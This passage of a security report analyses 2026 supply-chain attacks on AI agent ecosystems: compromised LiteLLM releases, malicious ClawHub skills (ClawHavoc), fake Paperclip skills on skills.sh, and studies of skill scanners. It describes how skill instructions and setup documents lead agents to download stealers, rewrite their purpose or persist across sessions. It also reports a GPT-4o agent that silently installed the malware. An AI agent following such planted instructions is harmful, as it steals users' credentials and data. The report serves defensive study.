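The owner's token had also let the attacker switch off protections on the source code and change the release workflow. The altered workflow fetched code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM's system then built and signed that code. The official source code for version 1.107.0 stayed clean, so comparing it with the package would have revealed the extra files. The security firm Socket found that the build records for the Docker image also contained the false repository's name,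 but a reader had to notice the added hyphen to recognize it as false.

Security firms spotted the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 until 13:23 UTC by LiteLLM's timing, or 13:20 by Wiz's. The Docker image was available until 14:20, under names that included "latest". People who had safely relied on the official image in March were exposed this time if they fetched it again during those two and a half hours.

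| Malicious release on PyPI | First noticed after | Time until quarantine or removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, March | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI gives no figure |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | Within 6 minutes | About 1 hour 44 minutes | About 49,000 |

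The first two rows measure the time from upload to the first report PyPI received, while the third measures the time from upload to detection by security firms, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, almost all of the delay in October came after detection, and PyPI kept offering the release for more than an hour and a half after some specialists knew it was malicious.

Wiz calculated the October download count from public download data. At the time, Socket put LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or around 237,000 in 104 minutes. The malicious version therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of normal traffic, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have pinned their versions or delayed updates after the first attack. But the two counts come from different sources and traffic varies with the time of day, so the drop is only weak evidence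 that habits changed.

The malware again used startup files, this time without the bug that had crashed machines in March. One was a .pth file, and another was sitecustomize.py, a file Python looks for at startup so that administrators can adjust its settings. The malware started a separate program that checked every hour for new code to download and run, so the attacker could change what the malware did after installation.

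These files also made the malware harder to remove. Users normally check or remove a Python package with pip, which is itself a Python program, so running it would start the malware again. LiteLLM told users to delete the files directly and preferably to rebuild the whole environment. Installing a clean version would not recover anything the malware had already sent, so users still had to replace every credential on the machine.

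The attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could reach, The Vanguard USA reports. The malware had also searched the gateway's database for AI provider keys. Wiz connected the tests to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on their victims' cloud accounts at the victims' expense. Attackers can profit from this access sooner than from the publishing tokens that TeamPCP sought in March.

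### Malware inside a working agent

MemOS gives agents long-term memory by storing information from earlier conversations and retrieving it when a later one seems to need it. In the September 2026 compromise, its plugin for OpenClaw ran the malware again at each memory lookup. An agent may look up memories many times in one conversation, whereas malware in a startup file runs only when a new Python process starts.

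The malware also exposed users' prompts. A memory plugin typically has access to these because it uses them to decide which memories are relevant. A company can replace a stolen key, but it can't undo the leak of a confidential plan or a patient's history that an employee typed into a prompt. People also paste passwords into prompts, and an inventory of the keys stored on a machine would not include them.

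The hijacked releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a library for building agents, on 17 November 2026 sought cloud access in another way, by requesting fresh tokens from the cloud service. Many programs that run in the cloud store no password. They request a temporary token when they need one, and the service grants it based on the machine or account they run under. Malicious code in the same program can make the same request. Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy remains useful, but they offer little protection while the malicious code is still running and can request another.

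The attack continued with version 1.26.2 after version 1.26.1 was quarantined. Quarantining a release stops people from installing it but does not necessarily stop the attacker from publishing another. Cline's users had been right to respond to the warning by updating to the newest version, but an agent-framework user who did the same after hearing about 1.26.1 could have installed 1.26.2.

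## ClawHub: open publishing of agent skills, and the screening added later

Attackers could publish malware from their own accounts on ClawHub, the registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, whereas TeamPCP had to steal a publishing token to put malware into LiteLLM. In early 2026 anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub, and the only restriction The Hacker News reports is that the publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old.

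According to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw did not separate a skill's permissions from the agent's, so a malicious skill could act through any account the agent was signed in to. People had connected their agents to email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes.

### ClawHavoc's false prerequisites

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026 and lists three more from the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

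Koi, the firm that had exposed postmark-mcp, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and disclosed the attack on 1 February. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

Some skills offered things people were searching for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summaries and connections to Google's office programs. Others had names similar to ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Antiy CERT found instruction files of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, that described each skill's functions in convincing detail. A section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup" claimed that the skill needed a helper program. It instructed Windows users to download a compressed file from GitHub and run the program inside, and Mac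 users to paste a command into the terminal.

The helper program was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys for servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows file contained a trojan that recorded keystrokes. The attackers locked this file with a password to keep automated scanners from opening it, and printed the password in the instructions so that a person could.

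Koi and Antiy CERT describe people who followed the instructions themselves, but an agent reads the same text and can act on it. Trend Micro, which sells security software, tested a similar skill with two language models. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped the installation. With GPT-4o, the agent either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it.

Six of Koi's 341 skills did not belong to the main campaign. Two provided a working search of a prediction market but contained a backdoor, about 180 lines into the code, that opened whenever somebody ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker the settings file where OpenClaw stored its keys for AI services. The other three required a fake authentication program.

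### From user reports to automated verdicts

ClawHub grew very quickly while its operators were still cleaning it up. The later figures come from two studies of skill scanners, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Skills on ClawHub | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | 2,857 | Koi |
| 5 February | 3,498, after removals | Antiy CERT |
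| 16 February | More than 10,700 | Koi |
| 4 April | More than 45,000 | Guo and colleagues |
| 31 May | 67,478 | Koc and colleagues |

The first measures relied on people. According to a GitHub notice of 3 February, the known malicious skills had been removed by hand. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, also added a way to report skills. According to documentation quoted by The Hacker News, each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. Antiy CERT puts the threshold at three.

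This reporting system was too limited for an attack of this size. At four reports per skill, hiding the 354 skills that one account uploaded on 31 January would take 1,416 reports. With each user limited to 20 reports, 71 users would have to use nearly all of theirs on one attacker. The rule was also open to abuse, since four hostile accounts could hide 20 legitimate skills.

Manual removal also missed some skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared on 3 February, while a copy with a slightly different name stayed available and gathered nearly 100 installations. Two days later, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills from one account still on ClawHub, with 14,285 downloads in total.

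By 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking files with many antivirus engines, had already analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills. It used a Gemini model to read each skill with its scripts and summarise what the skill did, regardless of its description. OpenClaw then added VirusTotal scanning to ClawHub. According to a summary on longform.social, the registry blocks downloads of skills that the scan classes as malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans every active skill daily.

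By the end of May, ClawHub had a fuller screening process called ClawScan. Three scanners examine a skill before it enters the catalogue. A language model then weighs their results, the skill's origin and its moderation record, and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues studied. The researchers, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe digital signatures as a final step that had been proposed but not yet introduced.

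ClawHub was growing too fast for people to review every skill, which helps explain why the verdicts came from a model. It gained about 56,800 skills in the 104 days after 16 February, or roughly 546 a day. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the new ones alone would take 91 hours of work a day, or more than eleven people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included. Updates to existing skills would add to this. Koi had already concluded in February, when ClawHub was a small fraction of this size, that manual review could no longer keep up.

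Koi released a checking tool, Clawdex, as a skill that users could install from ClawHub. Two weeks later, Koi reported that attackers had begun publishing fake security scanners there.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 17%. The highest comes from the antivirus company Bitdefender, based on skills it analysed in February, according to Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* (2026). *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest. For that study, the researchers ran suspicious skills and watched what they did. Other counts come from OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* (2026) and *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

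| Count | Date in 2026 | Sample | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi: 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | About 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub | Skills that a researcher confirmed as malicious |
| OpenSourceMalware: 386 | Up to 3 February | No fixed sample | Skills that shared one attacker's servers |
| Antiy CERT: 1,184 | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history, including removed items | Malicious packages from 12 accounts |
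| Bitdefender: 17% | February | Skills it chose to analyse | Skills with malicious payloads |
| *ClawdPwned*: 49 of 2,556 (1.9%) | Presented in 2026 | Public ClawHub skills | "Likely malicious" skills, judged against a standard list of AI security risks |
| Liu and colleagues: 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | January | Two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills that misbehaved in a test and that two reviewers judged malicious |

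The date of the audit matters most, because one burst of uploads accounts for most of the malicious skills counted in February. An audit of ClawHub on 30 January would have found only a handful. Without the 335 skills of ClawHavoc, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in other catalogues before the campaign began, so the two studies conflict much less than their headline figures suggest.

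The attack was also still growing while researchers were counting the malicious skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 up to 1 February. OpenSourceMalware updated its report on each of the next two days as the number rose. Its total of 386 matches the number of malicious skills that Antiy CERT dates to 31 January, but Antiy CERT may have taken the number from OpenSourceMalware, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

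Antiy CERT's 1,184 is larger because it includes everything the attackers had ever uploaded. It can't be used to calculate what share of the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub were malicious, because ClawHub had already removed most of the malicious packages. Koi's running total had reached only 824 by 16 February, eleven days after Antiy CERT published its figure. The two firms evidently counted different things, and Antiy CERT may have counted several versions of one skill separately.

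The definition of "malicious" can change the count of malicious skills as much as the date can. Snyk (2026) announced "1467 malicious payloads" in the headline of an audit on 5 February. Guo and colleagues, citing the same audit, give 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. The larger number is 36.8% of 3,984, so it probably covers every skill with any security finding, including careless but honest work. ClawHub's 206 "malicious" skills also include one that openly helps agents get past the tests websites use to keep out bots. A registry may reasonably refuse to distribute it, but the person who installs it is not necessarily a victim.

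Liu and colleagues used the strictest definition. They searched 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, where 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers read all 762 and confirmed 157.

Their figure is a minimum. They examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. The same rate across all 4,130 would add about 78 malicious skills. Most of the others contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, and it is unclear how many of these would have done harm. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

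These counts don't measure how many separate attackers there were. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages in Antiy CERT's list. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from real attacks and traced 81% of them to two accounts. One person with a script can raise a registry's malicious share by several percentage points in an afternoon, and a moderator can lower it just as fast by removing one account. The share of malicious skills also doesn't measure a user's chance of installing one, because a few skills get most of the downloads.

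Several of the firms that published these figures sell security products. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* promotes the company's free skill checker alongside its findings, and Koi advertised its product below its report. Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check its count.

### How far ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners in ClawScan on 67,453 skills, as they stood on 31 May. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against records of known threats. A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model, assesses how much damage a skill's instructions and requested abilities could cause, even if its author is honest.

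| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Share of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 6.8% |

More than half of the skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three.

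To measure agreement between two scanners, Koc and colleagues divide the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. Static analysis and SkillSpector agreed most:

- Flagged by both: 3,511
- Flagged by either: 4,434 + 32,856 − 3,511 = 33,779
- Agreement: 3,511 ÷ 33,779 = 10.4%

This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than static analysis does. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, agreement would have reached only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of skills overall. The results from VirusTotal and static analysis are stronger evidence of disagreement, because the two flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, or 6.5% of their combined total.

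SkillSpector's results show how different the scanners' tasks are. It flagged a third of the skills that ClawScan rated clean, but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious. SkillSpector mainly warns about broad permissions, so it may miss a credential stealer hidden in a bundled file if the skill's instructions are modest and sensible. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should not base admission on any one scanner's result.

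Their data cannot show which scanner is right. ClawScan's verdict comes from a language model that takes the scanners' results as input, so the last column of the table partly reflects how much weight the model gave each scanner. The researchers left human judgements out of this release and propose adding a set of skills labelled by people. They also point out that SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models, so the two may make the same mistakes.

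### Detection rates and false alarms

Measuring accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumably harmless ones, which they took from the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 by inserting known malware or manipulative prompts into ordinary skills. They ran each generated skill with a coding agent in an isolated environment, and kept it only if system records or a second language model confirmed the attack.

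They tested 12 scanner configurations, and these five show the range:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

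Scanners that use a language model to interpret the whole skill find most attacks but also flag many harmless skills. Scanners that look for specific signs of malware rarely raise false alarms, but they miss most of the malicious skills in the collection.

VirusTotal's detection rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9% when the test includes only the 703 skills from real attacks. This is because 609 of those skills deliver malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the 609. It detected only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly. Users could therefore expect VirusTotal to protect them well against another copy of ClawHavoc, but not against a new kind of attack.

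Even the 87.9% probably overstates how well VirusTotal works. Guo and colleagues started from public reports to find the real attacks, so antivirus companies had time to learn about them before the test. VirusTotal could do much worse on the day a skill is uploaded. The skill that Trend Micro examined had a fake prerequisite of the same kind, and VirusTotal had labelled the skill benign.

The four false alarms are also hard to generalise from, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which may have already removed skills that VirusTotal flagged. Across the whole registry in May, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan judged clean (1,847 skills). Some of these may be malicious skills that ClawScan missed, but 4.4% is much higher than 0.1%.

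Passing several scanners can therefore be weak evidence that a skill is safe. In the TrojanPony campaign of November 2026, the listing for a malicious skill showed three passed audits. AIR's experimental skill had also passed every scanner AIR tried. Three passes are reassuring only if each audit could have detected the attack. On ClawHub, 50 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict had not triggered any of the three scanners. For those skills, ClawScan relied on other information, such as their origin.

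### Why written instructions are hard to classify

An antivirus engine can recognise a malicious program by its contents, but the same instruction to install a helper program may be necessary in one skill and an attack in another. Guo and colleagues argue that the difference is whether the skill's advertised task justifies the action. To judge this, a scanner has to identify the task, determine what it normally requires and compare that with both the instructions and the code.

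Legitimate skills often contain alarming material. Koc and colleagues found that about four in five skills on ClawHub mention operations involving sensitive data. SkillSpector warned about data leaving the user's machine in 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones, because sending data is often a skill's whole purpose, as with one that emails a summary. Another clean skill reuses an existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, even though the skill openly documents what it does.

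A known publisher does not guarantee that a skill is safe either. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, and ClawScan marked it suspicious. The skill worked, but it also accepted commands through the Telegram messaging service without properly explaining this or clearly limiting who could send them. Koc and colleagues saw no malice in it, but the warning was useful because a stranger might have been able to send commands.

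Scanners miss more attacks when the attacks consist only of written instructions. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks that relied on malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on manipulative instructions. Cisco's scanner with a language model detected 96.5% and 83.1%, respectively. Both did worst on instructions to insert biased or false content into the agent's answers, catching about a third of them. Many legitimate skills also specify how an agent should answer, so an instruction that biases the answers can look like an ordinary style rule.

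Sentry's scanner is an exception. Its full mode still found 97.6% of such attacks in Guo and colleagues' tests, although they write in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on them. A language model can evidently detect most malicious instructions if it is set to flag skills readily enough, but it then also flags nearly one harmless skill in four.

The benchmark contains far more attacks of this type than researchers have found in practice. Guo and colleagues report that manipulative instructions were rare among the 703 real skills. Liu and colleagues report that 84.2% of the harmful elements in their collection were in the main instruction file. These findings are compatible because an instruction file can contain commands for the computer as well as text meant to influence the model, and Guo and colleagues classify a malicious command as a code attack even when it appears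 in that file.

Twelve of the 703 real skills attacked the agent instead of the computer. One added a command to the agent's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if nobody used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that the agent would collect other agents' instructions and spread the attacker's message to those agents. Conventional package scanners have no category for this kind of change because ordinary libraries don't have goals.

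Guo and colleagues paired older tools, combining scanners for malicious packages with detectors for manipulative prompts, but this did not solve the problem. When either tool could flag a skill on its own, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged almost every harmless one. When both had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but found no more than 5% of the attacks. Neither tool compared the code with the task described in the instructions.

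### What false alarms cost reviewers

Malicious skills are rare outside a campaign such as ClawHavoc, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose ClawHub receives 546 new skills a day and 0.3% are malicious, the share that ClawScan reported in May. With the rates that Guo and colleagues measured for Sentry's scanner, a typical day would bring:

- Malicious skills detected: 546 × 0.003 × 0.984 = 1.6
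- Harmless skills flagged: 544 × 0.234 = 127

At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take 21 hours to review. That is much less work than reading every new skill, but reviewers would still see roughly 80 harmless skills for each malicious one. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from security tools. Reviewers could likewise approve a malicious skill out of habit, and honest authors would have to wait for reviewers to clear their skills.

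At the rates measured for Snyk's scanner, the same registry would get about 11 false alarms a day, which one person could review in two hours. But that scanner missed 71% of the malicious skills in the benchmark. A registry with few staff may have to accept more missed attacks because it can't investigate all the warnings.

ClawHub leaves much of this work to its users by marking skills "suspicious", which means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it. In May, 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of the registry, had this verdict. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 4,250 hours. A user considering a single skill can spend ten minutes on it, but many will not know what to look for, and a warning on more than a third of the registry does little to help them choose.

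Testing skills by running them reduces false alarms, but people still have to check the results. Liu and colleagues processed all 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server. Two researchers then had to read the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and could not confirm 605 of them as malicious. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, whose normal behavior resembles an attack.

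## One attacker on two registries: the fake Paperclip packages and skills

Zenity Labs, whose parent company sells security for AI agents, also looks for malicious skills by running them and watching what they do. Late on 1 August 2026, its researchers found a family of malicious skills on skills.sh, a registry operated by the web-hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the skills to a GitHub account that had also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. The skills and packages used variants of the same credential stealer and sent the stolen data to the same server.

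Other people had spotted the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skills had been malicious for three weeks. Comparisons between registries usually involve different attackers and different malware. Here both were largely the same, so the difference in time is better evidence about the registries than most such comparisons provide.

| Date in 2026 | On PyPI | On skills.sh |
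|---|---|---|
| 5 July | | Clean copies of Paperclip's skills already show installs |
| 11 July | | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the skills are trending |
| 13 July | browser-use-headless appears and researchers spot it in under two hours | |
| 20 July | paperclip-ai appears and a researcher spots it within the hour | |
| 26 July | Last recorded downloads of both packages | |
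| 2 August | | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

### How the skills changed under their listing

Paperclip is an open-source program for managing a "company" of AI agents, and includes skills that teach an agent to use it. The real project belongs to the GitHub organisation paperclipai. On 2 July, the attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai, copied the whole project into it, and registered a domain that misspelled Paperclip's name. The attacker later set up a similar imitation of Browser Use, a tool that lets agents control a web browser.

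Vercel calls skills.sh "a leaderboard, not a registry". Its *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that anyone can put a skill in their own GitHub repository, and that the skill appears on the site once people install it, with no upload needed. The entry therefore follows a repository that its owner can edit at any time.

On 5 July, one of the fake skills showed 2,264 installs, and the skills' files were still unchanged copies of Paperclip's. The attacker put malicious code into the copied Paperclip server the next day but left the skills clean until 11 July. The entries kept their names and install counts when their contents changed, and that day they reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills. AIR had exploited the same gap between time of check and time of use in its experiment by changing a linked web page. This attacker changed the skills' own files,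 so rescanning them could have revealed the attack.

### The setup document

The attacker put the harmful step in a secondary file, which an agent would open only when the skill's instructions referred to it.

The main file of the fake paperclip-board skill was almost the same as the genuine one. The most important addition was a short paragraph of instructions for when Paperclip was not installed or not running. The agent was to read a setup document first, copy the project from its repository, and avoid Paperclip's official installation command. Someone who read only this file would have seen unusual installation advice but no malicious command.

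The setup document, which the attacker placed in seven folders, contained the command that downloaded encoded code from the attacker's server, decoded it, ran it and deleted the file. The web address looked like one that programs routinely use to check whether a server is working. The document then instructed the agent to install the attacker's copy of Paperclip, which it described as the only supported way to run the program. A user asked for permission at this point would have expected the agent to download and install something.

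According to Zenity Labs, the skills for planning and for managing agents referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup document. A reviewer who checked each skill separately could have approved one that led to the malware without containing it.

This route worked best against people who had installed the skill before Paperclip itself, because those already running the genuine program might never have needed the setup document. The server in the attacker's copy of Paperclip could also fetch the stealer when somebody listed, opened or created a company, and from 30 July an install script could fetch it too. On a Mac or Linux machine, the stealer looked in 127 places for login keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and the settings of AI coding tools.

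### What the 1.7 million installs measure

By 2 August, the displayed install counts of the fake skills added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar called these installs downloads in a headline and wrote of skills "hitting more victims than ever". The number of victims is unknown, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported Zenity Labs' warning that the total does not count individual victims.

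One reason is that the total adds up installs of related skills, which people could install together from one repository. On 11 July, six of the fake skills showed 46,600 installs between them, and the leading one showed 7,800. Since 6 × 7,800 is 46,800, all six must have had nearly the same count. The most likely explanation is that most installations fetched all six skills and were counted six times. Several individual skills later showed close to 300,000 installs each, so the number of separate installations may have been closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million.

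Even 300,000 installations would not mean 300,000 people. According to skills.sh's *Privacy* page, the site uses a fingerprint of the sender's network address and software to discard repeated installs, but only within the same hour. A build system that sets up a fresh machine every hour could add 24 installs a day for each skill. Vibe Index's *getpaperclipai/paperclip* listed 21 skills from the fake repository. If the site discards repeats separately for each skill, one address that reinstalled all 21 every hour from 5 July to 2 August would produce:

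- 21 skills × 24 hours × 28 days = 14,112 installs
- 1,700,000 ÷ 14,112 = about 120 addresses for the whole total

This calculation shows that the count is a poor measure of the number of users. There is reason to suspect that the attacker inflated it, though nobody has shown this. The fake entry, skills.sh's *paperclip-board* (2026), gives 2 July as the date the site first saw the skill, the same day the attacker created the repository. If an entry appears only after an installation, somebody installed an unknown copy within hours, and the attacker is the obvious candidate.

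The comparison with the genuine skills is also odd:

| Skill | Version | Installs shown | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclip-board | Fake | 130,500 | 3 |
| paperclip-board | Genuine | 22 | 73,000 |
| para-memory-files | Fake | 58,500 | 1 |
| para-memory-files | Genuine | 1,800 | 115,800 |

The figures for the genuine paperclip-board come from its entry on skills.sh. Those for the memory skill come from two listings on Claude Marketplaces, *Para Memory Files* for the fake and *PARA Memory Files* for the genuine one. The figures' dates differ by up to several weeks, which can hardly explain how a fake has almost 6,000 times as many installs as the original. People who confused the two names would not normally outnumber the product's own users by so much.

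A user who chose the skill with more installs would have chosen the malware. Star counts were a better warning sign than install counts here, although they had made AIR's skill look trustworthy. The fake entry also included the line "Originally from paperclipai/paperclip", which identified it as a copy but could have reassured a user in a hurry.

Within days of launching the site, Vercel had seen people trying to inflate their counts, and it built an AI agent to search for suspicious patterns. One example is a new skill from an unknown repository that enters the top ten with no outside discussion to explain its rise. The fake Paperclip skills appear to fit that description, but they were still trending when Zenity Labs found them.

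An installation also did not necessarily run the stealer. The count includes clean copies from before 11 July, and later copies ran it only if an agent followed the setup instructions or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. In Zenity Labs' tests, the stealer did collect credentials.

### Why the PyPI packages attracted attention sooner

The first package, browser-use-headless, was a working browser tool with the stealer added to one of its files, below about 90 blank lines. The stealer ran when a program imported that file. Amazon Inspector, a scanning service from AWS, and Kamil Mańkowski, who reports under the name kam193, both identified the package. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), its entry in the public database of malicious packages, is dated 19:50 UTC on 13 July.

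PyPI's structure makes this work easier. Each release has a version number and a fixed set of files, so a scanner can examine every new upload and refer to exactly what it examined. The OSV record lists the affected version and the hashes of its files, which other companies' tools can use to recognise the package. That month PyPI also began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison, so that an attacker with a stolen token cannot add malware to a version people have long trusted. An entry on skills.sh has no comparable fixed release.

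The OSV record also listed the attacker's domain, which had been in the fake skills' setup document since 11 July. Anyone who searched the skills for that domain on the evening of 13 July would have found the attack. But the record covered only the PyPI package, and nobody seems to have compared it with the contents of skills.sh, where the fake skills stayed up for another 20 days.

Vercel says Claude reads all the text files in the folder of every Skills.sh skill that somebody installs, and reviews the skill again when the folder's hash changes. The review is meant to flag encoded text that a command decodes and runs. By this description, the new setup document should have triggered a second review and failed it. Vercel also says it hides suspicious skills from its rankings, yet these kept trending. It is unclear from Zenity Labs' report whether the review missed the document, accepted its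 explanation, or no longer worked as Vercel described.

Outside companies, including Gen, Socket and Snyk, also audited the skills, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. *The trust layer for the agentic era* (Corrons, 2026) dates Gen's involvement to 17 February. However, skills.sh says it excludes a skill from the directory entirely only if the skill fails every audit, so one lenient auditor is enough to keep it listed.

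Audits of two other Paperclip skills show why a pass or a warning was hard to interpret. In April, Socket's *paperclip* (2026) flagged an unofficial skill whose installer did not match Paperclip's official publisher, and Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated the same skill critical. Nobody has shown that skill to be malicious, but the auditors noticed the kind of mismatch the July attack relied on. The unofficial skill's installer was in the main file, where it was easier to find. Later that month, Snyk's *paperclip-dev* (2026) gave a medium warning to one of Paperclip's genuine skills because it downloaded and ran code from the project's repository. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *paperclip-dev* (2026) passed it the same day. Users who were used to warnings about the real product would have learned little from a similar warning about the fake.

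### Other explanations for the gap

The attacks on the two registries differed. On PyPI, the package itself contained the stealer, so a scanner could detect code that read dozens of secret files and sent them out. The skill's setup document contained only a short command that fetched the stealer from elsewhere. PyPI's scanners might also have missed such a command in a package's documentation. This difference probably explains part of the delay, although Vercel had designed its review to catch such commands.

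PyPI's watchers may also have been unusually alert. OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026), published on 7 July, describes a separate group of fake Paperclip packages on npm, so the name had already attracted attention. The second PyPI package, paperclip-ai, then reused a known stealer and server. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the package's OSV record, assigns it to the same campaign as the first. The detection of paperclip-ai within an hour is therefore weak evidence of how quickly PyPI's watchers find unfamiliar malware.

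The comparison covers only two packages and one family of skills, so chance could also account for some of the difference. The LiteLLM and Telnyx releases in March were first reported after one to two hours, which suggests that the July times were fairly typical for PyPI. But the comparison leaves out any malware still hidden on PyPI and any malicious skills that skills.sh removed quickly without publicity. Detection isn't always fast on conventional package registries either, since the one malicious line in postmark-mcp went unreported on npm for about a week.

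### Detected is not the same as removed

Zenity Labs reports that both PyPI packages continued to record downloads until 26 July but does not explain why. An OSV record warns people and their tools about a package, but PyPI has to remove or quarantine the files separately. If PyPI did so only on 26 July, people could install the first package for 13 days. The fake skills were malicious on skills.sh for 22 days, so on that assumption the registries differed much less in length of exposure than in detection.

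PyPI may instead have acted quickly, and the later downloads may have come from mirrors and security researchers. Socket's *paperclip-ai* page shows zero weekly downloads for the second package, though that figure may have been out of date. Both packages recorded their last downloads on the same day, even though researchers had spotted them a week apart. This suggests a single cause, such as PyPI removing both projects together or a change in how downloads were counted. The public records don't include a removal time, so this case allows a firm comparison only of detection.

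On skills.sh, detection caused almost all the delay. Zenity Labs came across the skills after 21 days, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October, removal took longer than detection. Security firms spotted malicious version 1.107.0 within six minutes, but it stayed on PyPI for more than another hour and a half.

Some versions of the setup document also bypassed PyPI by directing agents to install the paperclip-ai file from the attacker's GitHub page. Removing the package from PyPI would not have affected those agents.

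Vercel does not appear to have announced changes to its checks in response. The outside audits continue, as Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit* (2026) of another skill on 9 October shows. According to SkillSafe, a security vendor, the site's API can return a hash of a skill's files if it has stored a snapshot of them. A user's software could compare that hash with the approved version's, which would have exposed the 11 July change. But the API may predate the attack, and it helps only if the software makes the comparison.

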